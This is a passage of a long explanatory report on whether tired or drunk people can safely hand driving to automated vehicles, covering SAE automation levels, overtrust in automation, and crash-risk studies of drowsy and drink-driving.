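# Handing the driving to an automated system when tired, drunk or unable to see well at night: risk, self-assessment and overtrust

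## What does it mean to hand over the driving?

Driving automation uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle. Carmakers sell most of it as an aid to a driver who stays in charge, while a few companies run cars that carry people with nobody at the wheel. One obvious use is to take over from people who are unfit to drive because they are tired, have been drinking or see badly in the dark. These conditions can make a crash more likely and also make it harder for the person to notice the added risk. For the handover to work, the system has to drive better than the person would in that condition, and the person has to be able to judge whether it will.

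A woman leaves a party at midnight, having been up since six in the morning. Her blood alcohol concentration (BAC, the grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, written as a percentage) is 0.10%, and the limit in most US states is 0.08%. Home is ten miles away. She can drive unaided, drive with her car's assistance system switched on, call a driverless taxi if one serves the area, call a taxi with a human driver, or sleep on the sofa.

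People might describe using either the assistance system or the driverless taxi as "letting the car drive", but she is still the driver when the assistance is on, while in the taxi she could be asleep. The comparison should also include having another person drive her and staying on the sofa, because a system that drives more safely than she would drunk may still be a worse choice than not travelling.

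### Supervisor, fallback, passenger

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, published by the standards body SAE International. SAE International (2018) defines each level by the parts that the human, the automation and the rest of the vehicle play in driving, rather than by how clever the car is. The level depends on which feature is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on a side street. Under the SAE standard, a person in the car is a driver, a "fallback-ready user" or a passenger.

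At Level 2, supervised driver assistance, the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must supervise the system. BMW's Highway Assistant is a current example. According to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), it lets drivers keep their hands off the wheel indefinitely at up to 81 mph and confirm a lane change by glancing at the mirror. They must still watch the traffic the whole time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control with or without a warning, so the driver may have to notice a failure unaided. The version of SAE's public chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, states that you are driving when these features are on, whatever your hands and feet are doing.

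At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving in set conditions, and the person does not have to watch the road. The system signals the person to take over when the car is about to leave those conditions or when something breaks. SAE International (2016) expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. The person therefore has to stay awake and able to drive.

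It is hard to name a Level 3 product available in late 2026 because the best-known ones have just been dropped. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports that BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to the middle of 2026. It worked on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz left its rival system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class and EQS. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the American version ran only in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph, so it would not have switched on at midnight. BMW's system was designed to work in the dark, but it could not have driven someone ten miles on ordinary roads. A Level 3 car of this type must be able to stop safely if nobody responds to its request to take over, but that could leave the driver stopped on a motorway, still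 away from home.

At Level 4, driverless operation, she is a passenger. The system drives within a set area or set conditions and must bring the car to a safe state by itself if it cannot continue. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) gives the example of a local driverless taxi, in which pedals and a steering wheel are optional. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs such taxis in several American cities.

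If she owned a Level 4 car, she would still have to check that it was ready and decide whether to engage the system before she became a passenger. These duties are listed in SAE's table of roles, reprinted in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. With a taxi, the operator does the checking, and she only has to order it.

When SAE International launched its scale, *Automated Driving* (2014) drew the key distinction at Level 2, where the human still does part of the driving. That distinction makes sense for deciding who is driving, but for someone who is drunk or half asleep, the line between Levels 3 and 4 is more useful, because at Level 3 and below somebody in the car must be fit to drive. Mercedes-Benz is now focusing on a Level 2 system that handles junctions, turns and traffic lights in town, and it does not expect Level 4 in its ordinary production cars until after 2030,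 Auto.cz reports. For some years, then, the automation in privately owned Mercedes cars will probably seem increasingly able to drive by itself but still need a sober person to supervise it.

### Trust, reliance and overtrust

The standard term for what a driver believes about an automated system is trust, and the term for how she uses it is reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the system on, not checking it or not correcting it. Trust usually increases reliance, but other things do too. For example, a woman who can't afford a taxi may rely on a system she barely trusts.

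Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do in the situation at hand, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation misuse, and its neglect or underuse disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill workers who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Kraus et al. (2019) point out in *The more you know* that drivers who distrust a car's automation keep driving by hand when it could have driven more safely.

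Heavy reliance alone is not evidence of overtrust. Someone who sleeps through a ride in a driverless taxi relies on it completely, but her trust is about right if the taxi can handle the route. Someone who sleeps behind the wheel of a Level 2 car behaves the same way, and she is overtrusting the car if she believes it can drive without her. If she knows it can't but is too tired to care, she is misusing the car without overtrusting it. To identify overtrust, researchers need to know what the person believed and what the system could do, and they can't learn either from counting how often drunk people turn the system on.

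A small simulator study shows how the same trust can be harmless in one situation and overtrust in another. Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, had 13 people drive with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but responds poorly to stationary objects. Participants reported their trust continuously through paddles on the steering wheel. The system handled everything in the first two scenarios, but at the end of the final scenario, a trailer ahead swerved to reveal a stopped vehicle. Of the ten people with usable data, eight had reported complete trust more than 84% of the time, and five of those eight crashed. Neither of the two habitually cautious drivers did. Among the nine who braked before any impact, higher trust during the event was associated with later braking (a correlation of 0.75). A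 simulator study with ten usable participants can't establish the size of the effect, but its design gets the concept right, because trust became overtrust when the stopped vehicle appeared.

The decision also depends on how much people trust their own driving, not just the machine. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a chapter on how people choose between automatic and manual control, traces some misuse and disuse to misjudging the value of either option. The woman at the party could judge the driverless taxi perfectly and still refuse it because she thinks she drives fine after four drinks.

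### Putting numbers on the danger

Most research on impaired driving reports a relative risk, which is the crash risk in one state divided by the crash risk in a reference state. If 10 in a million sober trips end in a crash and 60 in a million drunk trips do, the relative risk is 6. (The figures here are invented for the arithmetic.)

Researchers can rarely count all the trips, so many compare drivers who crashed with drivers who passed a similar place at a similar hour without crashing. Suppose 20 of 100 crashed drivers had been drinking, against 4 of 100 in the comparison group. The odds of drinking are 20 to 80 in the first group and 4 to 96 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 6. Because a crash is rare on any one trip, the odds ratio is very close to the relative risk.

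The odds ratio and the relative risk differ substantially when an event is common. If 20% of sober people and 60% of drunk people drift out of their lane in a simulator, the relative risk is 3 but the odds ratio is 6. Reading that odds ratio as "six times as likely" would overstate the relative risk by a factor of two.

To estimate the danger of the ten miles home from either ratio, she also needs an absolute risk, such as crashes per mile, and this varies a great deal between people. Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?*, cites figures for drivers aged 26 to 40. Those who drove about 1,300 km a year had 72.4 crashes per million km, those at about 8,500 km had 14.7, and those at about 25,500 km had 5.8. At the middle rate, a ten-mile trip carries a crash risk of roughly 1 in 4,200, and a relative risk of 6 would raise that to about 1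 in 700. For someone in the lowest-mileage group, the same multiplication gives about 1 in 140. These numbers are rough, since the averages mix all sorts of trips and a ratio measured in one group may not hold in another. Because crash rates differ twelvefold between these groups, the claim that a system is "safer per mile than a human" is hard to interpret without knowing which drivers it was compared with.

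### Calibration and resolution

A person's estimates of her own risk can have poor calibration or poor resolution. Calibration is how closely the estimates match the true values on average. Resolution is how well they rise and fall with the true values, regardless of the average error. Suppose Ann and Ben face the same four nights, with risk measured relative to a rested, sober trip. The numbers are again invented.

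| Night | True relative risk | Ann's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested and sober | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Tired | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| After drinking | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Tired and after drinking | 9 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Ann's guesses are perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, while Ben's are always half the true risk but have excellent resolution. Suppose both can take a taxi instead, with a risk of 3 on the same scale. Ann takes it every night, including two nights when driving would have been safer. Ben drives on three nights and is wrong to do so on one of them, when he has been drinking. If Ben doubled his guesses, he would make no mistakes. No such correction would help Ann, because she guesses 4 every night. If she guessed 2 every night instead, she would drive home even on the worst night.

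Doubling Ben's estimate corrects it only if his error stays the same from night to night. If alcohol shrinks his estimates, doubling them won't be enough when he most needs the correction.

Lee and See apply both words to trust in machines. A person has poor resolution if her trust in a system barely changes when what it can do changes a lot, for example when the car goes from a clear motorway into unlit roadworks.

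### How sober drivers rate themselves

To judge whether impairment makes people misjudge their driving, we need to know how well sober people judge theirs, and they are not obviously good at it. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked drivers in Sweden and the United States to rank themselves within their group. 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes thought they were safer than the median driver, the one in the middle of the ranking. Each country's sample had only about 80 people, but the result has held up. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the questions online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with drivers in their own state. On the original scale, 93% rated themselves safer than the median and 91% more skilled. On a scale with an explicit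 "average" option, the figure for skill fell to 78%.

A common response is that this is mathematically impossible. For the mean, it isn't. A few drivers with many crashes pull the mean up and leave most people below it. Elvik tests this on crash records, including those of 29,531 Connecticut drivers from the 1930s. Past crashes are partly luck, so he estimates each driver's long-run expected number by pulling the recorded count *x* towards the group mean:

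expected crashes = *x* + (mean ÷ variance) × (mean − *x*)

The drivers averaged 0.126 crashes over three years, with a variance of 0.145. Given those figures, the expected number of crashes for a driver with no recorded crashes is 0.110, which is below the mean, and 89% of the drivers had none. Across 11 datasets, Elvik finds that about 60% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean.

The upper end of that range looks too high. The formula gives every crash-free driver the same estimate, so it counts some risky drivers who got lucky as "safer than average". If true risks follow a gamma distribution, a usual assumption for crash counts, the Connecticut mean and variance imply that about 64% of drivers have a lower risk than the mean. That is still a majority, but most of Elvik's majorities are only 10 to 20% safer than the mean. The argument also can't directly justify the self-ratings of Svenson's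 drivers, because he asked about the median, and no more than half of any group can be above its median.

In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) give a reply that also covers the median. Their example has equal numbers of good, middling and bad drivers, whose chances of crashing in some period are 0, 2/5 and 4/5. Nobody knows their own type at the start. After the period, 60% of drivers have not crashed, and by Bayes' rule each of them should put the chance of being a good driver at 5/9. So 60% of drivers rate themselves in the top half, some of them wrongly, without any bias or bad reasoning.

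According to the same paper, if a share *y* of a population each believe they have at least a probability *q* of being in the top share *x*, their beliefs can all be rational only when *q* × *y* is no greater than *x*. In the data from Koppel and colleagues, 71% placed themselves among the safest 30% of drivers. If each meant that they had at least an even chance of being in that group, the product is 0.35, which is over the limit of 0.30. For skill, it is 0.30, which is at the limit. This is only weak evidence of real overconfidence about safety, because nobody knows what probability the respondents had in mind and online volunteers aren't a random sample of their states.

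Experiments that pin down the probabilities have had mixed results. The 2009 study, which had people bet on their rank in a quiz, found no overconfidence, but Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) found it in two stricter experiments that used easy quizzes. Difficulty seems to matter. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, confirmed that people rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at hard ones. Elvik complains that none of the driver surveys he reviewed checked the self-ratings against the same people's crash records.

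Sober drivers probably overrate themselves somewhat, but by less than the well-known percentages suggest. Even a perfect measure of this bias wouldn't tell the woman at the party whether to drive, because the surveys ask how people usually drive compared with others. She has to compare her driving tonight with her driving when rested and sober, and then with the taxi. That depends on resolution, her ability to tell when she would drive better or worse. A person can rank herself too high among other drivers all her life and still notice when she is too tired to drive.

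## How dangerous is driving while tired, and do tired drivers know it?

No breath test detects tiredness, and a driver who falls asleep and survives the crash is usually wide awake when the police arrive. Researchers therefore estimate the danger from what drivers remember about their sleep, from video of their eyes, or from crashes where investigators could work out what happened. These rough estimates suggest that driving after a night of very little sleep is about as dangerous as driving at the legal alcohol limit.

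### Crash risk by hours slept

*Acute Sleep Deprivation and Risk of Motor Vehicle Crash Involvement* (Tefft, 2016) used data from American crashes between 2005 and 2007. Federal investigators had gone to the scene, asked drivers when they had slept in the previous 24 hours, and decided whose error triggered the crash. The study compared the drivers who made that error with those who didn't. If the drivers who didn't are roughly a random sample of everyone on the road, their sleep shows how much drivers normally get. The odds ratio then approximates the relative risk, even though about half of the drivers in the study had triggered a crash.

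| Sleep in the previous 24 hours | Drivers who triggered the crash | Comparison drivers | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 74 | 6 | 11.5 (2.9–45.7) |
| 4 to 5 hours | 49 | 22 | 4.3 (2.2–8.3) |
| 5 to 6 hours | 99 | 59 | 1.9 (1.3–2.6) |
| 6 to 7 hours | 331 | 286 | 1.3 (1.1–1.7) |
| 7 hours or more | 3,026 | 3,282 | 1 (reference) |

Tefft weighted the sample to represent crashes nationwide and adjusted for age, time of day and other factors, so the ratios don't follow directly from the counts. The figure of 11.5 rests on only six comparison drivers, so the true value could be anything from 3 to 46. The estimate for four to five hours is firmer. Tefft compares it with two large government studies, which estimated a relative risk of 2.7 to 3.9 at a BAC of 0.08%.

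Some features of the data probably make these ratios too low. The investigators left out crashes between midnight and 6 am, when sleepiness does the most harm. *The Heavy Vehicle Study*, an Australian research protocol, cites an earlier odds ratio of 5.6 for car drivers on the road between 2 and 5 am. Mathias, writing about a later version of Tefft's analysis, reports an objection that a driver who didn't trigger a crash may still have been too slow to swerve. That would put some sleepy drivers in the comparison group and lower the ratios. Alcohol could make the ratios too high, because fewer than 4% of the drivers took an alcohol test and drinking may explain some of the crashes that the table attributes to short sleep.

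The woman at the party has been up since six, so by midnight she can't have slept more than six hours in the last 24. That puts her on the border between the ratios of 1.3 and 1.9. Laboratory studies that Tefft summarises suggest the danger is greater. In one, people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination test as they did at a BAC of 0.05%. In another, simulated driving was about as erratic after 18.5 hours awake as at 0.05%, and after 21 hours as at 0.08%. After 18 hours awake, she might drive like someone who has been drinking, even if she had drunk no alcohol.

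Tired drivers can crash without falling asleep. In Safety+Health's *The more sleep drivers miss, the higher their risk*, Tefft says that nearly a third of the drivers with under four hours' sleep nodded off while driving. About as many made other mistakes, such as steering back too sharply or running off the road. Drivers who plan to keep going until they feel their heads drop are overlooking the risk of these other mistakes.

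### Counting drowsy drivers in fatal crashes

American police attribute very few deaths to drowsiness. The official count for 2023 was 633, according to Macek (2026), a review for the Governors Highway Safety Association. Many officers have no training in recognising the signs of drowsiness, and some crash forms have nowhere to record it. William Horrey of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, says in Streetsblog's *Drowsy Driving Deaths May Be 10x More Frequent Than Official Stats Show* (2024) that the crashes drowsiness tends to cause often leave no driver to interview.

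*Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2024) gives a much higher estimate, that 17.6% of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver (95% interval 11.9% to 23.4%). Those crashes killed an estimated 29,834 people in five years, more than seven times the number in police data.

The Foundation started from a smaller federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Investigators interviewed drivers and checked medical and police records, but couldn't establish whether 41% of the drivers, including 83% of those who died, had been drowsy. For the drivers whose state was known, the Foundation fitted a statistical model relating drowsiness to factors such as the time of day, the driver's age, the type of crash and reported alcohol use. The researchers used the model to estimate each remaining driver's probability of being drowsy,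 then randomly classified the driver as drowsy or not according to that probability. They did this ten times and used the variation between the results to measure the uncertainty. Then they applied the model to all 208,727 drivers of cars and other light vehicles in fatal crashes over the five years.

To check the model, the researchers hid the known answers for a random 40% of drivers and had the model fill them in. Over 100 such trials, the estimated share of drowsy drivers differed from the true share by an average of 0.7 percentage points. That error is small, but the answers missing from the real data are concentrated among drivers who died, not spread randomly. The test therefore can't show whether those drivers were drowsy as often as survivors of similar crashes.

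The investigators' definition biases the estimate in the other direction, because it counts only drivers who were sleeping or dozing and leaves out those who were awake but slow. The 17.6% also covers all crashes that involved a drowsy driver, whether or not drowsiness caused them. About a third of the drowsy drivers had been drinking, and 20% of drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher were drowsy, compared with 11% of sober drivers.

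Researchers can use cameras to check for drowsiness without relying on anyone's memory. Macek describes a study that put them in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers between 2010 and 2013. Researchers looked at drivers' eyes in the minutes before 701 crashes and judged the driver drowsy in about 9% of all crashes and 10.8% of those serious enough to report to the police. They judged drivers drowsy in 1.57% of ordinary driving, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 6 to 8. The ratio is crude because it isn't adjusted for the hour or the road, and most of the crashes were minor. Still, the findings support the view that the police count is far too low.

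### Measuring sleepiness at the wheel

To find out whether drivers know how sleepy they are, researchers need to compare how sleepy they feel with a measure that doesn't rely on their opinion. People usually rate how sleepy they feel on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 ("fighting sleep"). A rating of 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, and 7 means sleepy but making no effort to stay awake.

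A common objective measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are more than 80% closed, usually over several minutes. Long, slow closures raise it much more than quick blinks do. Researchers can also measure how much the car weaves by calculating the standard deviation of its position in the lane.

These measures capture different things. A driver might feel very tired and still steer well, or feel fine while her eyes keep closing. If her rating doesn't match an eyelid measure, she has misjudged her eyelids but not necessarily her driving.

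### A night drive in a simulator

*Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives* (Gaspar and Carney, 2023) is the fullest test of how these measures relate to the decision to stop. The AAA Foundation funded the study, which was done at the University of Iowa. Ninety people aged 21 to 55 drove 150 miles of simulated motorway in the dark, starting at 11 pm or 2.30 am. On average, they had been up since about 7 am, and the rules barred naps and afternoon caffeine. Roughly every 20 miles, they could stop at a rest area to nap in a comfortable chair, drink coffee or walk around.

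To imitate the urge to get home, the researchers told participants they would get $50, plus a dollar for every minute under three hours, up to another $50. They would lose all of it if they crashed or drove off the road. Nobody did either, and everyone in fact received $100.

Drivers rated their sleepiness at four of the seven rest areas on the route, whether or not they stopped. The researchers also reviewed a minute of video from just before each of these four rest areas, frame by frame, to measure the percentage of time the driver's eyes were fully closed, a stricter version of PERCLOS. They classed values up to 12.5% as low drowsiness and values above 25% as high.

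| Driver's own rating | Low by eye closure | Moderate by eye closure | High by eye closure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 32 | 80 | 16 | 128 |
| Moderate (5–7) | 17 | 65 | 18 | 100 |
| High (8–9) | 7 | 64 | 30 | 101 |

The study is known for two figures of about 75%. On 96 of the 128 occasions (75%) when drivers gave themselves a low drowsiness rating, their eye closure was moderate or high. On 23 of the 30 occasions when they gave themselves the maximum rating of 9, they drove past the rest area (77%, which the report describes as "more than 75%"). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) describes both figures on its web page for the study as if they were shares of drivers, but they are shares of occasions, and the same driver could account for several.

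The awareness figure sounds worse than it is. Eye closure was moderate or high on 83% of all occasions, so people who picked their ratings at random would have been "wrong" about 83% of their low ratings. The ratings did have some resolution, though it was weak. Eye closure was high on 13% of the occasions with a low rating, 18% with a moderate one and 30% with a high one. Calibration is harder to judge, because the researchers chose where to divide both scales, and a 5 on one isn't inherently equivalent to 12.5% on the other.

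The eye data are also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the report, the median eye closure for the 46 occasions with a rating of 3 is 27%, above the cut-off for high drowsiness. At least 23 of those occasions should therefore count as high, but the table has only 16 high occasions for all ratings from 1 to 4, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

Drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness look more accurate when compared with how they drove. Cars weaved more when drivers rated themselves sleepier, while the link between weaving and eye closure, which the researchers call a gold standard, was not statistically significant. On this evidence, self-ratings were no worse a guide to steering than eye closure.

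Drivers also sometimes acted on feeling sleepy. Each extra point on the sleepiness scale raised the odds of taking a break by 84%, whereas eye closure, weaving and time at the wheel had no detectable effect once the model included the sleepiness rating. But 44 of the 90 drivers never stopped. Drivers attributed just under 40% of the 57 breaks to drowsiness and only two to bad driving.

Driving on may have been a reasonable choice in the simulator. A non-stop drive at the 65 mph limit would take about 138 minutes and earn a bonus of about $41. The average first break lasted eight minutes and cost about $8, while the possible loss from a crash or road departure was $91. A break was therefore financially worthwhile only if it cut the chance of either by about nine percentage points. No one crashed or left the road, and breaks made no measurable difference to weaving over the next 20 minutes.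 People may be more careful when their lives are at stake, but a real rest area at 3 am is often less inviting than a private room in a university building.

### Two weeks of short nights

The people in Iowa had mostly slept normally the night before. Many tired drivers have slept slightly too little for weeks, and they may be worse at judging how tired they are. *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) randomly assigned healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. In a companion experiment, another group went three nights without sleep. All 48 participants in the two experiments took repeated tests of attention and thinking and rated how sleepy they felt.

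In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance kept getting worse for the full two weeks. By the end, the deficits were as large as those after up to two nights without sleep. Participants' sleepiness ratings jumped at the start and then rose only slightly. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, three days without sleep raised ratings on the seven-point Stanford Sleepiness Scale by more than two points, while two weeks of short nights raised them by about one. Ratings rose at statistically indistinguishable rates in the four-hour and six-hour groups, although the four-hour group performed worse.

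Van Dongen and colleagues found that the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day predicted lapses of attention in all the groups. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, about two hours more than that. After 14 days, she has built up roughly 30 hours of extra wakefulness, but she may feel hardly sleepier than she did on the third day. She couldn't correct her estimate of her impairment by doubling it, as Ben could with his estimates of risk, because the gap between how impaired she feels and how she performs grows as the days go by.

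The experiment didn't involve driving, and people rated how sleepy they were rather than how well they were doing. We can only infer that they didn't know how far their performance had slipped, because someone might feel only a bit sleepy and still realise that she has become slow.

Gottlieb, Ellenbogen and colleagues (*Sleep deficiency and motor vehicle crash risk in the general population*, 2018) found that people who slept six hours a night had a 33% higher crash risk than those who slept seven or eight. The association also held among people who didn't report excessive sleepiness. The study was observational, so some other difference between short and longer sleepers may account for part of the gap.

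People also differ in how badly they cope without sleep. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, concluded that this vulnerability is a lasting personal trait. Leproult et al. (2003) reported that differences in how alert people feel without sleep are also stable, but unrelated to differences in their objectively measured alertness. It is therefore risky to pick a driver by asking who feels most awake, because the friend who complains most about a late night may drive no worse than the one who says she is fine. This is less of a problem when one person compares how she feels tonight with how she feels on her own normal nights.

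### Noticing, predicting and acting

The question of whether tired drivers know they are tired covers at least three abilities: noticing sleepiness, predicting that they are about to fall asleep, and acting on either. People can be good at one and bad at another, which explains much of the apparent conflict between studies.

After a single long day or a bad night, most people notice that they are sleepy. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, participants who had been awake for 21 hours felt sleepier and were less vigilant. *Resident Physicians are at Increased Risk for Dangerous Driving*, a research review, reports that hospital doctors in training felt sleepier after a night on call and sleepier still after a simulated drive. Simulator studies by Horne and Baulk in 2004 and by Williamson and colleagues in 2014 also found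 that drivers could tell when they were getting sleepier.

Feeling sleepy also seems to be linked to crashes on real roads. *Complaints of Poor Sleep and Risk of Traffic Accidents*, a French study, asked 272 drivers in hospital after a crash and 272 drivers at police road checks how sleepy they had been ten minutes earlier. Ratings of 7 to 9 came from 5.1% of the crashed drivers and 0.7% of the others. Only about 16 people gave such ratings, a crash may distort a driver's memory, and drivers interviewed at a police check have a reason to say they were alert. Even so, drivers who feel very sleepy should take the feeling seriously, and those who don't should be wary of treating that as a sign they are safe to drive, especially after weeks of short nights.

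Drivers seem to find it harder to predict when they will fall asleep. According to Gaspar and Carney, Reyner and Horne (1998) found that drowsy drivers generally knew they were drowsy, but some underestimated how likely they were to fall asleep soon. Gaspar and Carney also cite 1999 interviews with drivers who had fallen asleep and crashed, 60% of whom said they had felt moderately drowsy at most. These interviews leave out drivers who felt very drowsy and pulled over in time, so they can't show how often drivers in general don't realise they are about to fall asleep. But they show that some people fall asleep at the wheel without feeling that they are about to, or at least without remembering that feeling. Williamson's participants did better as a group, since those who thought they might soon fall asleep were more likely to crash in the simulator afterwards.

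Failing to act on tiredness may be a bigger problem than failing to notice it. In the AAA Foundation's 2023 survey, which Macek reports, 19.5% of American adults said that in the past 30 days they had driven when so tired that they had a hard time keeping their eyes open. They must have noticed their tiredness to answer yes. In another survey she cites, 24% of long-haul truck drivers said they often carried on despite fatigue, bad weather or heavy traffic. Some of these people probably had a shift to finish or no other way home. Knowing better how tired they were wouldn't have changed that, but a cheap ride in a driverless taxi might have. Supervised driver assistance would have been a poor substitute, since it needs an alert driver and can make a tired one sleepier.

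## How dangerous is driving after drinking, and do drinkers know it?

Police can measure alcohol with a roadside breath test, so researchers know much more about the risk of driving drunk than of driving tired. Crash risk is roughly 1.5 to 2 times the sober level at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05% and three to four times at 0.08%, and it climbs steeply above that. Most drinkers can tell that they are drunk, but they are worse at judging how badly they would drive, and they can stop feeling drunk before their driving recovers.

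### How crash risk rises with blood alcohol

*Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) describes a study that NHTSA, the American road safety agency, commissioned in Virginia Beach, Virginia. For 20 months, research teams went to crashes at all hours and asked the drivers for a breath sample. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time of day and sampled two passing drivers for each driver who had crashed. People drink and drive mostly at night, so without this matching the researchers might have attributed the dangers of a dark road at 2 am to alcohol.

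The teams tested 3,353 crashed drivers and 6,868 comparison drivers. Of these, 95 crashed drivers and 26 comparison drivers had a BAC of 0.08% or more, which gives an odds ratio of about 7.7 relative to sober drivers. Compton and Berning estimated the risk at each BAC by fitting a smooth curve to the data and adjusting it for age and sex.

An earlier study, *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (Blomberg, Peck and colleagues, 2005), used the same design in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. It covered 2,871 crashes, with 4,919 crashed drivers and 10,066 comparison drivers. The table gives the relative risks from both studies. The earlier study's figures are as reported by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research.

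| BAC | Virginia Beach | Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.08% | 3.9 | not given |
| 0.10% | 5.6 | just over 4 |
| 0.15% | 12.2 | over 20 |

The curves differ most at 0.15%, probably because of drivers who never gave a breath sample. In the earlier study, 91.7% of the crashed drivers available for testing gave one, but only 81.3% did when those who fled the scene are counted. Drunk drivers have an obvious reason to flee, so Compton, Blomberg and colleagues (2002), in *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving*, corrected for missing drivers, as well as for age, sex, marital status and ethnicity. The correction made the curve steeper and moved the start of the rise down to just above 0.03%.

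The Virginia Beach curve has no such correction, and the teams there excluded anyone too impaired to give informed consent. That would have removed some of the drunkest crashed drivers, so 12.2 is probably too low. For the earlier curve, which they call "the Blomberg model", Compton and Berning give a relative risk of 2.66 at 0.10%, well below SWOV's figure of just over 4. The two figures may come from versions of the model with and without the correction.

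A few sips of alcohol are unlikely to halve anyone's crash risk, although the Virginia Beach curve shows a relative risk of 0.54 at a blood alcohol level of 0.01%. In a separate analysis, drivers below 0.05% who had taken no other drugs had an odds ratio of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.29, so the data are compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a small harm. People who drive after a single drink may be more careful than average in other ways.

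For the woman at the party, whose BAC is 0.10%, these estimates put the relative risk between 2.7 and 5.6. At the middle crash rate used earlier, about 1 in 4,200 for a ten-mile trip, her chance of a crash would be between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 750. Both studies compared drinkers with sober people on the same road at the same hour, so the ratio excludes any extra danger that driving at midnight poses to everyone.

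### Serious crashes and young drivers

Most of the crashes in these studies were minor. In Virginia Beach, two-thirds damaged only property, and 15 of 2,682 killed someone. Alcohol raises the risk of a serious crash much more than the risk of a minor one. According to Compton and Berning, *Driving Under the Influence of Drugs, Alcohol and Medicines*, a study of seriously and fatally injured drivers in nine European countries, estimated a relative risk of 5 to 30 for a BAC between 0.08% and 0.12%, and 20 to 200 above that. The ranges are wide partly because some of the estimates are based on very few drivers.

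*Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk* compared 1,944 American drivers in fatal crashes with 7,719 others. The odds ratio for a fatal crash was 2.65 at a BAC of 0.01% to 0.07% and 63 at 0.08% or more. These ratios aren't adjusted for age or sex. The higher one combines people just over the limit with people at two or three times the limit, so it can't be applied directly to someone at 0.10%.

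Part of the increase arises because drink-drivers' crashes tend to be more severe. Garrisson, Scholey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability*, cite an estimate that the odds of serious injury or death in a crash are about 3.5 times higher for drink-drivers. Multiplying that by the Virginia Beach figure of 5.6 for any crash gives a relative risk of about 20 for a serious crash at a blood alcohol level of 0.10%. This rough estimate falls within the European range.

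*The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* reanalysed the Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale data and found that alcohol increased the risk for drivers under 21 by more than the separate effects of age and BAC would predict. SWOV cites a relative risk of 1.4 for this group at a BAC of only 0.01% to 0.03%.

### Guessing your own BAC

The woman needs to know her BAC to use any of these curves. If she has no breathalyser, she can estimate it by counting her drinks or by how drunk she feels.

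Counting drinks works in principle because alcohol spreads through the water in the body. BAC depends on how much alcohol a person has absorbed and not yet broken down, relative to the amount of water in their body. The same drink therefore raises BAC more in a small person than in a large one, and usually more in a woman than in a man of the same weight.

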